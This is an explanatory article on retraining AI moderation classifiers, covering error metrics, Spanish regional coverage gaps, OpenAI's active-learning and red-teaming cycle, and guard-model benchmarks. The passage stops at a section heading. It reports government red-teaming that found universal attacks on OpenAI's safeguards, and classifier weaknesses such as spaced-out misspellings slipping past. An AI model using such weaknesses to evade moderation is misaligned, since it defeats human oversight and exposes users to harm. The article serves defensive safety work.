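# Retraining moderation classifiers on newly found unsafe outputs, in Spanish and other languages

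## Moderation classifiers, their two kinds of error, and low-resource languages

A moderation classifier is a model that estimates whether a piece of text breaks a content policy. Companies that run AI assistants use these classifiers to check users' messages, the assistant's replies, or both. Social media platforms use similar models on posts. No classifier catches everything. When someone finds an unsafe output that the classifier missed, the company can label it, gather or write similar examples, and retrain the classifier on data that includes them all.

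Most published AI safety research focuses on English, and a classifier that does well on English text can be much weaker on the same content in another language. Although Spanish has more digital text than almost any other language, classifiers can still work poorly for parts of the Spanish-speaking world.

### From text to action

OpenAI's free moderation service, described in its developer guide, has a common design. A developer sends text or an image, and the service returns an overall true-or-false flag, along with a true-or-false value and a score between 0 and 1 for each category of harm. A higher score indicates greater confidence that the content belongs in that category. The 13 categories include threatening harassment, hate, instructions for self-harm and advice on illicit acts.

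A threshold turns a score into a flag. With the threshold at 0.5, a text that scores 0.62 for violence is flagged as violent and one that scores 0.41 is not. The application can then hide the message, send it to a human reviewer or act against the account, among other responses. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy rather than as automatic blocking decisions. It also warns that custom policies built on the scores may need recalibration because it plans to keep upgrading the underlying model.

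Many newer classifiers are guard models, which are language models adapted to check the prompts or responses of another model. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of how such systems handle reclaimed slurs, describes two with different outputs. Google's ShieldGemma takes a text and a written policy and returns the probability that the text violates the policy, with a threshold of 0.5. AllenAI's WildGuard returns three yes-or-no labels, for whether the user's request is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. These labels don't identify the category of harm, so an operator can't use them alone to be stricter about self-harm than about profanity.

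The moderation classifier is separate from the assistant's own refusals. Developers train the assistant to decline harmful requests in its replies, whereas the classifier only scores text. When a developer asks OpenAI for moderation scores alongside a generated response, the assistant generates the response as usual, and the developer is supposed to check the scores before showing it to anyone. A good refusal can trigger a flag because it may discuss the harmful thing it declines to help with, so a flag on an output is weak evidence that the assistant misbehaved.

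In a system that blocks flagged messages, an unsafe output reaches the user only if the assistant writes it and the classifier misses it. Suppose, for illustration, that an assistant complies with 5% of harmful requests in some language and the classifier misses 40% of unsafe outputs in that language. If these failures were independent, 2% of harmful requests would result in the user seeing unsafe text. The failures probably aren't independent, though. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) points out that the assistant and the classifier both depend on recognising harm in the language of the input. If both handle a language poorly, they will tend to fail on the same requests, which would push the figure above 2%.

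### Counting the errors

A classifier can let harmful text through (a miss, or false negative) or flag harmless text (a false alarm, or false positive). Take a service that receives 1,000,000 Spanish messages a day, of which 0.2% are harmful, and a classifier that catches 60% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. One day looks like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
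| Harmful | 1,200 | 800 | 2,000 |
| Harmless | 9,980 | 988,020 | 998,000 |
| Total | 11,180 | 988,820 | 1,000,000 |

The standard measures come straight from these cells:

- Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, here 1,200 / 2,000 = 60%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 9,980 / 998,000 = 1%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that really are harmful, here 1,200 / 11,180, or about 11%.
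- F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ into one number, their harmonic mean, $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$. Here it is about 0.18.

So roughly nine flags in ten are wrong, even though a false positive rate of 1% sounds small. Harmless messages outnumber harmful ones by 499 to 1, and 1% of a very large number swamps 60% of a small one. If the service blocks automatically, it blocks 9,980 innocent messages a day. If it sends flags to human reviewers, they read 11,180 messages to find 1,200. The 800 misses land in nobody's queue, so the operator learns about them only by going looking or from a complaint. (They aren't necessarily 800 unsafe replies, because the assistant may have refused some of them.)

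Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is nearly useless here because a classifier that never flagged anything would be 99.8% accurate, compared with 98.9% for this one.

A rate of 0.2% is realistic for a single category. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) described an early version of OpenAI's classifier and had human labellers check a random sample of traffic. The labellers found hateful content in 0.17% of the sample and self-harm content in 0.09%. But 3.4% of the sample had at least one undesired label, with sexual content the largest group. Because precision depends on the traffic as well as the classifier, the classifier above would have a precision of about 68% at a 3.4% rate, with the same recall and false positive rate.

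This makes benchmark scores easy to misread. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) introduces a small open guard model with an average F1 of 90.9 out of 100 over seven test sets, an average false positive rate of 4.3% and a miss rate of 9.5%. At those rates, the Spanish day above would produce 1,810 catches and about 42,900 false alarms, a precision of 4%. That estimate is too low, because safety benchmarks lean towards borderline prompts and everyday messages would probably trigger false alarms far less often. Still, an F1 of 90 on a test set full of harmful items is a poor guide to how many flags will be right in service.

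### Thresholds and ranking

An operator who finds 800 misses a day unacceptable can lower the threshold, so that the classifier catches more harmful items but also raises more false alarms. Plotting precision against recall at every threshold from 1 down to 0 gives the precision-recall curve. The area under it (AUPRC) summarizes how well the classifier does over all thresholds, with 1 as a perfect score. A classifier that scored texts at random would get an area about equal to the share of harmful items, so roughly 0.002 on the Spanish traffic and 0.5 on a test set that is half harmful. AUPRC figures are therefore comparable only on the same test data. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists AUPRCs for the company's current moderation model from 0.950 for sexual content down to 0.637 for threatening harassment, measured on public data when the model came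 out in 2024.

What an area can't show is whether the threshold somebody actually chose is a sensible one. Sabadin and colleagues ran two open guard models on Spanish test cases, some containing implicit hate (hateful statements without slurs or swearing) and some containing harmless look-alikes, such as a sentence that quotes hate in order to condemn it. PolyGuard flagged 63.5% of the look-alikes and missed 4.3% of the hate. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B flagged 30.5% and missed 9.3%. One seems trigger-happy and the other more relaxed. Yet when the researchers measured how often each model scored a hateful case above a harmless one, they got 0.82 and 0.81, where 0.5 is chance. The two models tell the cases apart about equally well, and they draw the line in different places. (Neither was built for hate-speech moderation, so the error rates shouldn't be read as typical of their normal work.)

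Retraining can improve how a classifier ranks outputs. Moving the threshold takes much less work but leaves the ranking unchanged, so it is worth checking first which of the two a language needs. The same threshold can be strict in one language and lax in another if scores in the two languages sit at different levels. A coverage gap is a difference between languages in the same classifier's recall or false positive rate. Both rates need to be reported for each language, because a classifier that rarely flags anything in a language will have few false positives there and will look fair to anyone who checks only those.

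### Where Spanish ranks

Researchers usually sort languages by how much data exists in them. The most common scheme comes from Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020), in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*, who placed about 2,500 languages on two axes. For unlabelled text they counted Wikipedia pages. For labelled data they counted the datasets listed in two large catalogues of language resources, LDC and ELRA. Six classes came out:

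| Class | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | English, Spanish, German, Japanese, French | 7 | 2.5 billion |
| 4 | Russian, Hungarian, Vietnamese, Dutch, Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 3 | Indonesian, Ukrainian, Cebuano, Afrikaans, Hebrew | 28 | 1.1 billion |
| 2 | Zulu, Konkani, Lao, Maltese, Irish | 19 | 300 million |
| 1 | Cherokee, Fijian, Greenlandic, Bhojpuri, Navajo | 222 | 1.0 billion |
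| 0 | Dahalo, Warlpiri, Popoloca, Wallisian, Bora | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |

Joshi and colleagues put Spanish in their top class. Nicholas and Bhatia (2023), in *Toward Better Automated Content Moderation in Low-Resource Languages*, also call it very high-resource, but note that English has orders of magnitude more good data than any other language. It is less clear where lower-resource languages begin. Nicholas and Bhatia count Vietnamese among them, while Joshi and colleagues put it one class below the top.

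The problem with using this ranking for moderation is that its second axis counts catalogued datasets for any task, such as translation, parsing or speech recognition. These datasets need not include labels showing which Spanish sentences break a content policy.

### What Spanish can still be short of

Spanish has fewer hate-speech datasets than English. In *From Languages to Geographies*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) searched for such datasets in eight widely spoken languages and found 75 that they could obtain, including 29 in English, 12 in Arabic and 7 in Spanish. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications and found that Spanish appears mostly in large multilingual evaluations and is seldom studied on its own.

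These counts cover only public work, and companies also hold their own labelled data. Such data seems to have helped OpenAI, whose *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) reports that the new model scored higher in Spanish on an internal test than the previous one had in English. Classifiers may handle Spanish reasonably well on average, but they have weak spots in more local uses of the language.

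Spanish varies by region. *Beyond Binary Classification* (2026), a study of sexism in social media videos, separates the Spanish of Spain from six Latin American groups: Andean, Antillean, Chilean, Continental Caribbean, Mexican and Central American, and Rioplatense (Argentina, Paraguay and Uruguay). The training data don't cover these regions evenly. Tonneau and colleagues worked out the home countries of the people who wrote 13,273 Spanish tweets from four hate-speech datasets, about a quarter of all the posts in the Spanish datasets they surveyed. Most of these people were in Chile or Spain. Colombia, Venezuela and Peru had far fewer than their numbers of speakers would suggest. Chile's share came largely from one dataset, whose creators had searched for posts with Chilean keywords. With only a handful of datasets, a single project can skew the data considerably.

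Because of that imbalance, slang causes both kinds of error. Tonneau and colleagues give the example of *fregar*, which can have a misogynistic undertone in Spain but not in Ecuador. A classifier that learned the word in posts from Spain may flag harmless Ecuadorean posts, and it may miss Ecuadorean insults that weren't in its training data. *Exploring Large Language Models for Hate Speech Detection in Rioplatense Spanish* (2024) argues for dialect-specific data on similar grounds. More than a tenth of native Spanish speakers are thought to use the Rioplatense variety. The problem isn't limited to Spanish. *TWGuard* (2026), which concerns moderation for Taiwan, observes that support for a language doesn't imply reliable performance across its regional varieties.

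Lopetegui, Riabi and Seddah (2024), in *Common Ground, Diverse Roots*, stress that the varieties of Spanish overlap heavily and that many sentences are equally valid in several of them. A threat in plain words probably reads much the same in Lima and in Madrid. If so, regional errors occur in the fraction of messages that use local vocabulary, and an average over all Spanish text will barely reflect them.

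Some harms are also local, because the groups that are targeted for abuse differ between countries. Tonneau and colleagues mention the Fulani, who are a frequent target of online hate in Nigeria but not in the United States or Britain, although English is used in all three. Policies also reflect the context of a particular country. Markov and colleagues acknowledged that much of their data came from a US-centric context and that they had designed their categories to fit it. One category, for sexual acts that might be illegal, followed US law most closely.

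Calling Spanish "low-resource" is confusing, because it is short only of safety labels, and only for certain regions and subjects. The term is better kept for languages with little digital text, such as Lao or Zulu. The difference affects how much new labels can help. A language model already reads Spanish well and mainly needs examples of what the policy does and doesn't allow. It may not understand a sentence in Lao, and a few hundred labels won't teach it the language.

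Retraining a classifier means adding newly labelled examples, such as Spanish texts it misclassified, to its training data and training it further or from scratch, so that its scores for similar texts change. The assistant can stay unchanged because the classifier is a separate model. *HaloGuard 1.0* notes that an operator can update, calibrate and deploy the classifier independently.

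## How findings become training data: the cycle OpenAI described

Collecting harmful text to retrain on is slow if people just read through traffic. When Markov and colleagues sampled the prompts that users sent to OpenAI's models, 0.017% contained hateful threats, so a labeller would have to read nearly 6,000 prompts on average to find one. To find such text faster, OpenAI used a repeating cycle. It sampled its production traffic (the text passing through its live services), scored it with the current classifier and used the scores to pick items for people to label. It then checked the labels, retrained the classifier, tried to make the new version fail and fixed the faults it found.

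OpenAI has since replaced the 2022 classifier, but in June 2026 it was still referring developers to the 2022 paper for an explanation of how OpenAI generates and labels data. Few companies have described such a cycle in as much detail.

### Choosing what to label

Labeling data for this cycle requires a written policy. OpenAI's policy had five main categories (sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment) and three severe subcategories (sexual content involving minors, threatening hate and graphic violence). The classifier gave a separate score for each of the eight. The policy also described permitted text that resembles prohibited text, such as sex education or a hateful remark quoted in order to comment on it.

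OpenAI began each round by drawing a large random sample of production data, masking personal information and scoring every item with the latest classifier. It then chose items for labelling by three routes in parallel:

- Random choice, which keeps part of the new data representative of ordinary traffic.
- High scores, meaning a random draw from the items that score above some threshold in a category. Most of the harmful text comes in this way, along with the classifier's more confident false alarms.
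- Uncertainty, meaning the items whose score in a category is closest to 0.5. A label on one of these tells the classifier something about where the line runs.

The last two routes are forms of active learning, which uses the current classifier's scores to choose which new items people should label. Both miss a harmful message that the classifier scores at 0.02, because that score is neither high nor uncertain. Only random selection can pick up such a message, and it rarely does. In the Spanish example from the previous section, about one unflagged message in 1,240 was harmful. If a classifier gives low scores to most harmful text in some language, score-based selection will find little of it. Somebody has to look for these misses, which is one reason to have red teams (people or programs that deliberately try to make a system fail).

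After pooling the three sets, OpenAI weighted each group in proportion to the square root of its number of items. If one group has 10,000 items and another has 100, proportional sampling would give the smaller group about 1% of the places. The square roots are 100 and 10, so the smaller group instead gets about 9%. This makes the selection more varied, though larger groups still get more places. Markov and colleagues say only that they formed the groups from "certain metadata". If the metadata included language, a language with 5% of the pool would have had about 19% of the selection, counting everything else as a single group.

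The balance between the routes also shifted over time, as OpenAI moved effort towards the categories that most needed it.

### Checking the labels

Labellers disagree about what counts as hate or harassment, and vague instructions make them disagree more. OpenAI held regular sessions to review borderline cases and items that its outside annotators and its own auditors had labelled differently. It then rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions and more examples.

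Accuracy is a poor measure for the audits because harmful items are so rare. An annotator who never applied the self-harm label would still agree with an auditor on nearly every item in a random sample.

Markov and colleagues instead drew 20 items for each category. Ten came from items that annotators had labelled as undesired, to expose labels applied too freely. The other ten came from items to which the classifier gave a probability above 50%, to help estimate how much the annotators were missing. The auditor labelled all 20, and the team computed the annotators' F1 score, treating the auditor's labels as correct.

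Suppose the auditor upholds eight of the first ten. In the other ten, the auditor finds eight harmful items, and the annotators had caught six of them with no false alarms. The annotators then have 14 correct positives, two wrong ones and two misses, for an F1 of 0.875. One more wrong positive among the first ten would lower the F1 to about 0.84, so a single audit of this size can detect a badly misunderstood category but not a subtle drift. Separate figures for each category at least show which part of the instructions to teach again.

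OpenAI also checked for errors already in the training data. It periodically split the training set in two, trained a model on each half and used each model to score the other half. The team flagged items where the model's prediction contradicted the existing label. Auditors then reviewed a random sample of the flagged items, and if more than 30% of the sample had wrong labels, annotators relabelled the whole flagged set.

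Both checks rely on a classifier to flag suspicious items. If the annotators and the classifier both miss a Chilean insult, it won't be among the ten high-scoring items, and neither half-trained model is likely to contradict its "harmless" label. An operator working on Spanish would probably want an auditor who knows the regional variety to read some items that no model flagged.

### What choosing by score gained

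To test whether active learning was worth the effort, Markov and colleagues ran the cycle twice from the same starting point, once using their selection strategy and once selecting examples at random. Each run began with 6,000 labelled examples from public data. In each of three rounds, they trained a classifier, tested it on about 5,500 items of production traffic, used it to score 500,000 more, and chose about 2,000 of those for labelling. Both runs therefore ended with about 12,000 training examples and had the same labelling costs.

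The batches had very different contents. The last two columns below show how many items a batch of 2,000 would contain, based on the published percentages.

| Category | Share, random choice | Share, active learning | Items per 2,000, random | Items per 2,000, active |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 30 | 511 |
| Hate | 0.17% | 3.09% | 3 | 62 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 2 | 37 |
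| Threatening hate | 0.03% | 0.67% | under 1 | 13 |
| Any undesired label | 3.4% | 40% | 69 | 809 |

Annotators labeling 2,000 randomly selected items would probably find no threatening hate. Active learning found about 22 times as much of it as random selection did, and improved the classifiers more in every category. Markov and colleagues report that performance improved up to tenfold for rare categories.

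Still, at a rate of 0.03%, the 500,000 scored items would have contained around 150 cases of threatening hate, so finding 13 left more than 90% of them in the pool. This is partly because only 2,000 items could be selected across eight categories. Markov and colleagues describe their strategy as quite simple, and they did not try diversity sampling, which picks items that are unlike one another, because they lacked the computing power. Leaving it out might matter for a language with several regional varieties, where 37 self-harm messages from one country could all use the same few phrases.

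### Probing and red-teaming the new version

A retrained classifier can label text correctly for the wrong reason, and a test set drawn from the same data won't reveal this. OpenAI looked for such cases automatically by deleting pieces of a training example, one after another, until the classifier's score for it fell below 0.8. The classifier's decision had depended on the text left just before that point. The average example shrank from 722 characters to 16. About 97% of the remaining fragments were unsafe, so the classifier was usually responding to unsafe content.

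The other 3% were more informative. Full stops raised some scores. Some fragments were long and close to the original example, which suggests that the classifier had memorised it. The classifier also handled misspellings badly, so it could miss most of an insult whose letters were spaced out.

The classifier could also flag the harmless phrase "all immigrants" as hate. Of the 21 training examples that contained this phrase, 17 were hateful and only 4 were safe, so the classifier had apparently learned to associate the phrase itself with hate. With so few examples, a dozen more harmless sentences containing it might have prevented the error.

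OpenAI's staff also red-teamed each new version by hand before release. They found two more faults of the same kind:

- Text containing "#" got high hate scores. Many of the hateful training examples came from academic collections of short tweets, so the hashtag sign had become evidence of hate.
- Words that can refer to race, such as "black", raised the scores for hate and violence. The classifier should flag "I hate black people!" and leave "I hate black cats!" alone. An earlier version had confidently marked the bare words "black women" as hateful.

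Both of these are false alarms. If a team responded to every red-team exercise by adding only the harmful text the classifier had missed to the training data, it would make such errors worse, because each new hateful example that mentions a group strengthens the link between the group's name and hate.

### Turning a fault into a patch

OpenAI responded with synthetic data, training examples that a model writes or a program fills in from templates. A typical template was "[subject] is selfish". It became a hateful example when filled with the name of an ethnic group and a harmless one when filled with an object, such as "black blanket". Both versions contain the insult and the word "black", so neither can predict the label alone. The classifier does better by learning that an insult and a group must occur together. To address the hashtag problem, the team also changed the mix of sources so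 that tweets no longer dominated the hateful examples.

These patches helped but did not remove the bias. Markov and colleagues acknowledge that the word "gay" could still raise the hate score and that "her" could still raise the sexual score. They had only partly dealt with misspellings and memorised examples.

OpenAI also used synthetic data in two other ways. There was hardly any public data for self-harm and graphic violence, so OpenAI had GPT-3 write examples. It built the prompts from randomly chosen elements, in one case requesting a forum post by a teenager about a friend's self-harm the week before, with the word "camera", a few spelling errors and no use of the phrase "self-harm". OpenAI used these texts to train the first version of the classifier and to give annotators practice. Later, for subcategories that stayed rare after several rounds of active learning, the team gave the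 model real undesired examples and asked for more like them. People labelled the results and checked them for bias, and the classifier improved.

Adding synthetic data without that human step made the classifier worse. OpenAI generated twice as many synthetic examples as it had labelled ones and took each label from the prompt, so anything the model wrote in response to a request for hateful text counted as hateful. Earlier studies had found that similar data helped, but most started with only a handful of real labels. Markov and colleagues suspect that wrong labels do more harm once a large, clean dataset exists. If so, their result may not carry over to a language with very few safety labels.

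### What each kind of data was worth

The clearest evidence of each data source's value comes from an experiment that added the sources one at a time. Markov and colleagues trained one classifier on about 90,000 public examples, a second on those plus 69,000 curated synthetic examples, and a third on all of these plus 60,000 labelled items from production. They measured each classifier's AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve) on production traffic.

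| Category | Public only | Plus 69,000 synthetic | Plus 60,000 production |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Threatening hate | 0.393 | 0.570 | 0.851 |
| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.326 | 0.453 |
| Sexual content | 0.698 | 0.726 | 0.943 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.592 | 0.779 | 0.911 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

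For hate, the synthetic examples added 0.134 and the smaller batch of production examples added 0.292. The synthetic examples had almost no effect on self-harm, and performance on graphic violence got worse. The templates were about insults to groups, and both hate categories did improve, but the largest gain was in sexual content involving minors. Markov and colleagues don't explain why. So it is hard to predict which categories a batch of synthetic data will improve, and the same batch can make others worse.

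The production examples had an advantage because the test also used production traffic, but this was fair, since real traffic is what the classifier has to handle. OpenAI's traffic was long texts, often prompts containing worked examples, while public datasets mostly hold short posts from sites like Twitter and Wikipedia. However, nobody trained a version on public and production data without the synthetic examples, so the table can't show whether the synthetic examples still helped once production data was added.

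There was also plenty of production text that no one had labelled. OpenAI tried to use it through domain adversarial training, which pushes a classifier to represent text from two sources in the same way. A feature extractor $f_z$ turns each text into a list of numbers, and a second network, the critic $f_d$, turns that list into a single number. The critic's objective is the gap between its average output on the source texts $\mathcal{D}_s$ (here, the labelled data) and on the target texts $\mathcal{D}_t$ (here, the unlabelled production data):

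$$\mathcal{L}_d = \left| \, \mathbb{E}_{x \in \mathcal{D}_s} f_d(f_z(x)) - \mathbb{E}_{x \in \mathcal{D}_t} f_d(f_z(x)) \, \right|$$

Training adjusts the critic to widen this gap and the feature extractor to shrink it while still classifying the labelled examples correctly. If this works, the features reveal little about where a text came from, and what the classifier learned from public posts should apply better to production traffic.

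With 100,000 unlabelled production items and only public labels, this technique raised the self-harm score from 0.063 to 0.281. Once the training set included the 60,000 labelled production items, the score rose only from 0.621 to 0.632, and the hate score fell from 0.843 to 0.818. So the technique was useful mainly while labels were scarce. Combining English labels with unlabelled Spanish text would be a similar use, but Markov and colleagues didn't try it across languages.

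### Languages in 2022 and 2024

Only about 5% of the training samples in the 2022 system were in languages other than English. If that share held for the largest training set above, about 11,000 examples would have covered all other languages and all eight categories. About 4% of the samples in OpenAI's public test set were non-English. Markov and colleagues wrote that they had "not yet rigorously evaluated or optimized" performance on non-English text because the vast majority of their traffic was in English. They expected improvement to require more non-English data, and perhaps changes to the model or to how it splits text into pieces.

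Retraining a classifier on user traffic will tend to improve it most in the languages users already write in. Spanish speakers who use the service a lot will supply examples in Spanish, but there will be few examples in languages with few users.

OpenAI released the successor model, omni-moderation, in September 2024. It is based on GPT-4o, a much more capable multilingual model. OpenAI tested it on an internal set of difficult examples in 40 languages and reported that it improved on the previous model by 42% overall, with gains in 98% of the languages. Scores in low-resource languages such as Khmer and Swati improved by 70%. The new model's scores in Spanish and eight other languages, including German, Polish, Vietnamese and Indonesian, were higher than the old model's score in English.

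The biggest gains were in Telugu (6.4 times), Bengali (5.6 times) and Marathi (4.6 times). These multiples are large mostly because the old model scored so poorly. The measure was again AUPRC, which can't exceed 1, so the Telugu score must have started at 0.16 or lower. On this test, the old classifier was close to useless in a language with tens of millions of speakers.

Progress on mostly English text looks more uneven. The 2022 paper and the 2026 information sheet both give AUPRCs on a public test set, and both link to the same released data:

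| Category | 2022 model | 2024 model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sexual content | 0.970 | 0.950 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.764 | 0.872 |
| Hate | 0.797 | 0.790 |
| Threatening hate | 0.727 | 0.711 |
| Violence | 0.737 | 0.875 |
| Graphic violence | 0.606 | 0.822 |
| Harassment | 0.619 | 0.832 |
| Self-harm | 0.807 | 0.841 |

Results for violence and harassment improved a lot, while results for hate stayed about the same. Changes in the category definitions or errors in the test labels could explain part of this, so small differences mean little. Still, the uneven results are a reason to be careful with the 42% figure, because an average over categories and languages can rise substantially while one category in one language doesn't change.

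OpenAI hasn't explained how it achieved the multilingual gains. A better underlying model, more labelled data in other languages, synthetic or translated examples, and more active learning could each have contributed. OpenAI describes the training data only "at a high level", as the product of a loop that combines real-world data stripped of identifying details, active learning, expert annotation and targeted synthetic data. Neither this description nor the 2024 announcement gives the amount of training data in each language, or recall and false positive rates by language at the thresholds the service uses. A company trying to repeat the result for Spanish therefore wouldn't know whether to spend money on labels or on a stronger base model. One guess, based on the size of the gains in Telugu and Bengali, is that GPT-4o was responsible, since a classifier built on a model that handles a language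 better needs fewer labels in it.

OpenAI also calibrated the new scores, so that about 70% of content scoring 0.7 should violate the policy. But this is an average, so the scores could still be too high in one language and too low in another.

OpenAI's moderation service has no general text classifier newer than omni-moderation. OpenAI shut off the service's older text-only models in October 2025, and its developer guide still directs developers to omni-moderation. The company has also released a pair of open models called gpt-oss-safeguard. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* says they are for classifying content against a policy the operator supplies.

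OpenAI's newest moderation model, from November 2026, detects child sexual abuse material and handles only images. OpenAI (2026) published a model card covering the dataset's composition, the training, and performance across demographic groups. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, called publishing the card a rare move in a field where platforms have relied on a few opaque classifiers. An equally detailed card for the text model, broken down by language, would clarify much of what is unclear about 2024.

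### From outside findings to focused training

In 2022, OpenAI did its red-teaming internally, which Markov and colleagues said would not scale. By 2025 it was also using outside campaigns, and one of them provides a public example of specific findings that led to classifier training. That example concerns biology rather than a language.

In May 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, began trying to get past OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. The work covered ChatGPT Agent, an assistant that browses the web and carries out tasks, and later GPT-5. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* system card describes two classifiers. A fast one picks out anything related to biology, and a slower reasoning model then decides whether it falls into a prohibited category.

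The institute's testers had far more access than an ordinary attacker. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), they could use unreleased prototypes, versions of the assistant with some of its guardrails removed, and internal policy guidance. They could also read the monitoring model's reasoning and switch off individual safeguards to test the others separately. Separate testing is useful for retraining because a failure of the whole system doesn't show which part needs the new data.

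The two teams met roughly once a week. The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked again. Over four rounds the institute found seven universal attacks, methods that work across many harmful requests, and OpenAI patched all seven. The wider collaboration produced more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to fix the product's engineering, some to fix how it enforced its policies, and some to do focused training of its classifiers.

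Retraining was only one of several remedies. In some cases, the product's configuration let harmful content pass in or out without triggering moderation, which new training data could not have fixed. Under OpenAI's procedure for flaws found after launch, the response team may similarly check that a reported attack can be reproduced and that the safeguards missed it. It can then patch the automated systems, update the policy and the tests, and decide whether a model needs retraining. The same checks make sense for a harmful Spanish reply that reached a user, since the classifier may never have received the text.

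OpenAI also used findings as test items. It evaluated the reasoning monitor on a deliberately hard set that included attacks an earlier version had missed and borderline questions, all labelled by biology experts. The monitor caught 83.8% of the harmful items, and 64.7% of its flags were correct. OpenAI says it accepted more false alarms to catch more harmful items. Past misses are a good source of hard tests if they are kept out of the training data, because a classifier trained on them will score well even if it has learned nothing general.

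It is hard to tell how much the focused training achieved. OpenAI reports that, in the AI Security Institute's view, the full system became substantially stronger, and by the end a universal attack required sophisticated techniques and set off many flags during development. The institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms the in-depth access but gives no measurements. Neither organisation has published the classifiers' recall before and after the training, so the effect of retraining can't be separated from that of the other fixes.

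In 2026 the institute tested the safeguards on a later model, GPT-5.5, against malicious hacking requests. The institute's experts found a universal attack that worked on every malicious query OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. For the next version, GPT-5.6, OpenAI used automated red-teaming to find more such attacks and extended its safeguards to cover them.

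Each round of changes can also undo earlier ones, as the drop in the graphic violence score after OpenAI added synthetic data in 2022 suggests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), on preparations for the model that followed, describes regression testing, in which the company reruns the attacks from all previous testing periods to check that the safeguards still stop them.

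## How much current classifiers miss outside English

OpenAI doesn't publish recall by language for its moderation service, so most public evidence on coverage gaps comes from tests of open guard models. Teams that build a new guard usually compare it with about a dozen existing ones and publish the results. They have an incentive to choose tests and settings that suit their own model, so the new guard's scores deserve the most caution. For languages other than English, these comparisons rely mostly on two test sets, PolyGuardPrompts and RTP-LX. A third, BabelSafe, came out in 2026 and is based on local regulation instead of English examples.

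### English harms in translation

PolyGuardPrompts has about 29,000 items in 17 languages, including Spanish, and covers 14 categories of hazard. Each of the about 1,700 English items is translated into the other 16 languages, so the share of harmful items is the same in every language and F1 scores can be compared between them. Testers can run a guard on the users' prompts or on the assistant's responses.

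Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *YuFeng-XGuard*, ran 16 guards on the prompts, counting different modes of the same guard separately. They reported results for nine languages individually and pooled the other eight. Ten of their results are below, as F1 scores out of 100.

| Guard | English | Spanish | Difference | Arabic | Eight others, pooled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 88.2 | 86.9 | 1.3 | 85.3 | 85.8 |
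| PolyGuard-7B | 88.9 | 87.0 | 1.9 | 85.4 | 85.7 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, strict | 89.8 | 87.2 | 2.6 | 85.9 | 86.4 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, loose | 86.7 | 84.1 | 2.6 | 81.9 | 82.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 87.2 | 84.2 | 3.0 | 82.6 | 82.8 |
| WildGuard | 88.8 | 83.1 | 5.7 | 52.8 | 70.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 76.8 | 70.9 | 5.9 | 64.1 | 68.2 |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 56.6 | 49.3 | 7.3 | 40.5 | 45.2 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 74.4 | 65.9 | 8.5 | 58.2 | 60.8 |
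| Nemotron Guard V2 (8B) | 82.6 | 62.4 | 20.2 | 49.8 | 55.2 |

Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard is the team's own model. The Llama Guards come from Meta and Nemotron Guard from Nvidia. Qwen3Guard sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe. Its strict mode counts controversial text as unsafe, and its loose mode counts it as safe.

All 16 guards scored higher in English than in Spanish, but for 11 of them the difference was 3 points or less. Spanish had the highest score of the eight named non-English languages, or tied for it, for 14 of the 16 guards. Only a few guards had large gaps, but a guard that scores well in English can still have one. WildGuard scored within a point of the best guard in English, yet its Arabic score was 36 points lower than its English score.

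A gap of 2.6 points in F1 can mean a real difference in how many harmful prompts a classifier misses. Suppose, for illustration, that Qwen3Guard in strict mode catches 900 of every 1,000 harmful English prompts. Its English F1 of 89.8 then implies about 104 false alarms. If the number of false alarms is the same in Spanish, an F1 of 87.2 means that it catches about 854 harmful prompts, so misses rise from 100 to 146. If the gap came entirely from false alarms instead, false alarms would rise from 104 to 164. Lin and colleagues published only F1 by language, so it is impossible to tell which case is closer to the truth.

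Some of the gap may also come from the translations. In *SingGuard*, a paper on Ant Group's guard model, Bai, He and colleagues (2026) warn that translating a harmful text can weaken its intent or change which label is correct. They were describing their training data, but the same could happen in a test set. If translation made a Spanish prompt harmless but its label stayed "harmful", a guard that correctly passed it would be marked as missing it.

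Scores on responses matter more to a team that wants to catch unsafe outputs. They are lower than the scores on prompts in every language, partly because only about 18% of the responses in PolyGuardPrompts are harmful, compared with about 43% of the prompts, so false alarms lower F1 more. The gap between English and Spanish stays small for the better guards. YuFeng-XGuard-8B scored 81.4 in English and 79.9 in Spanish, Qwen3Guard in strict mode scored 79.3 and 78.0, and gpt-oss-safeguard did slightly better in Spanish. Llama Guard 4 dropped from 66.0 in English to 56.0 in Spanish.

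### Toxic prompts, and how precision hides misses

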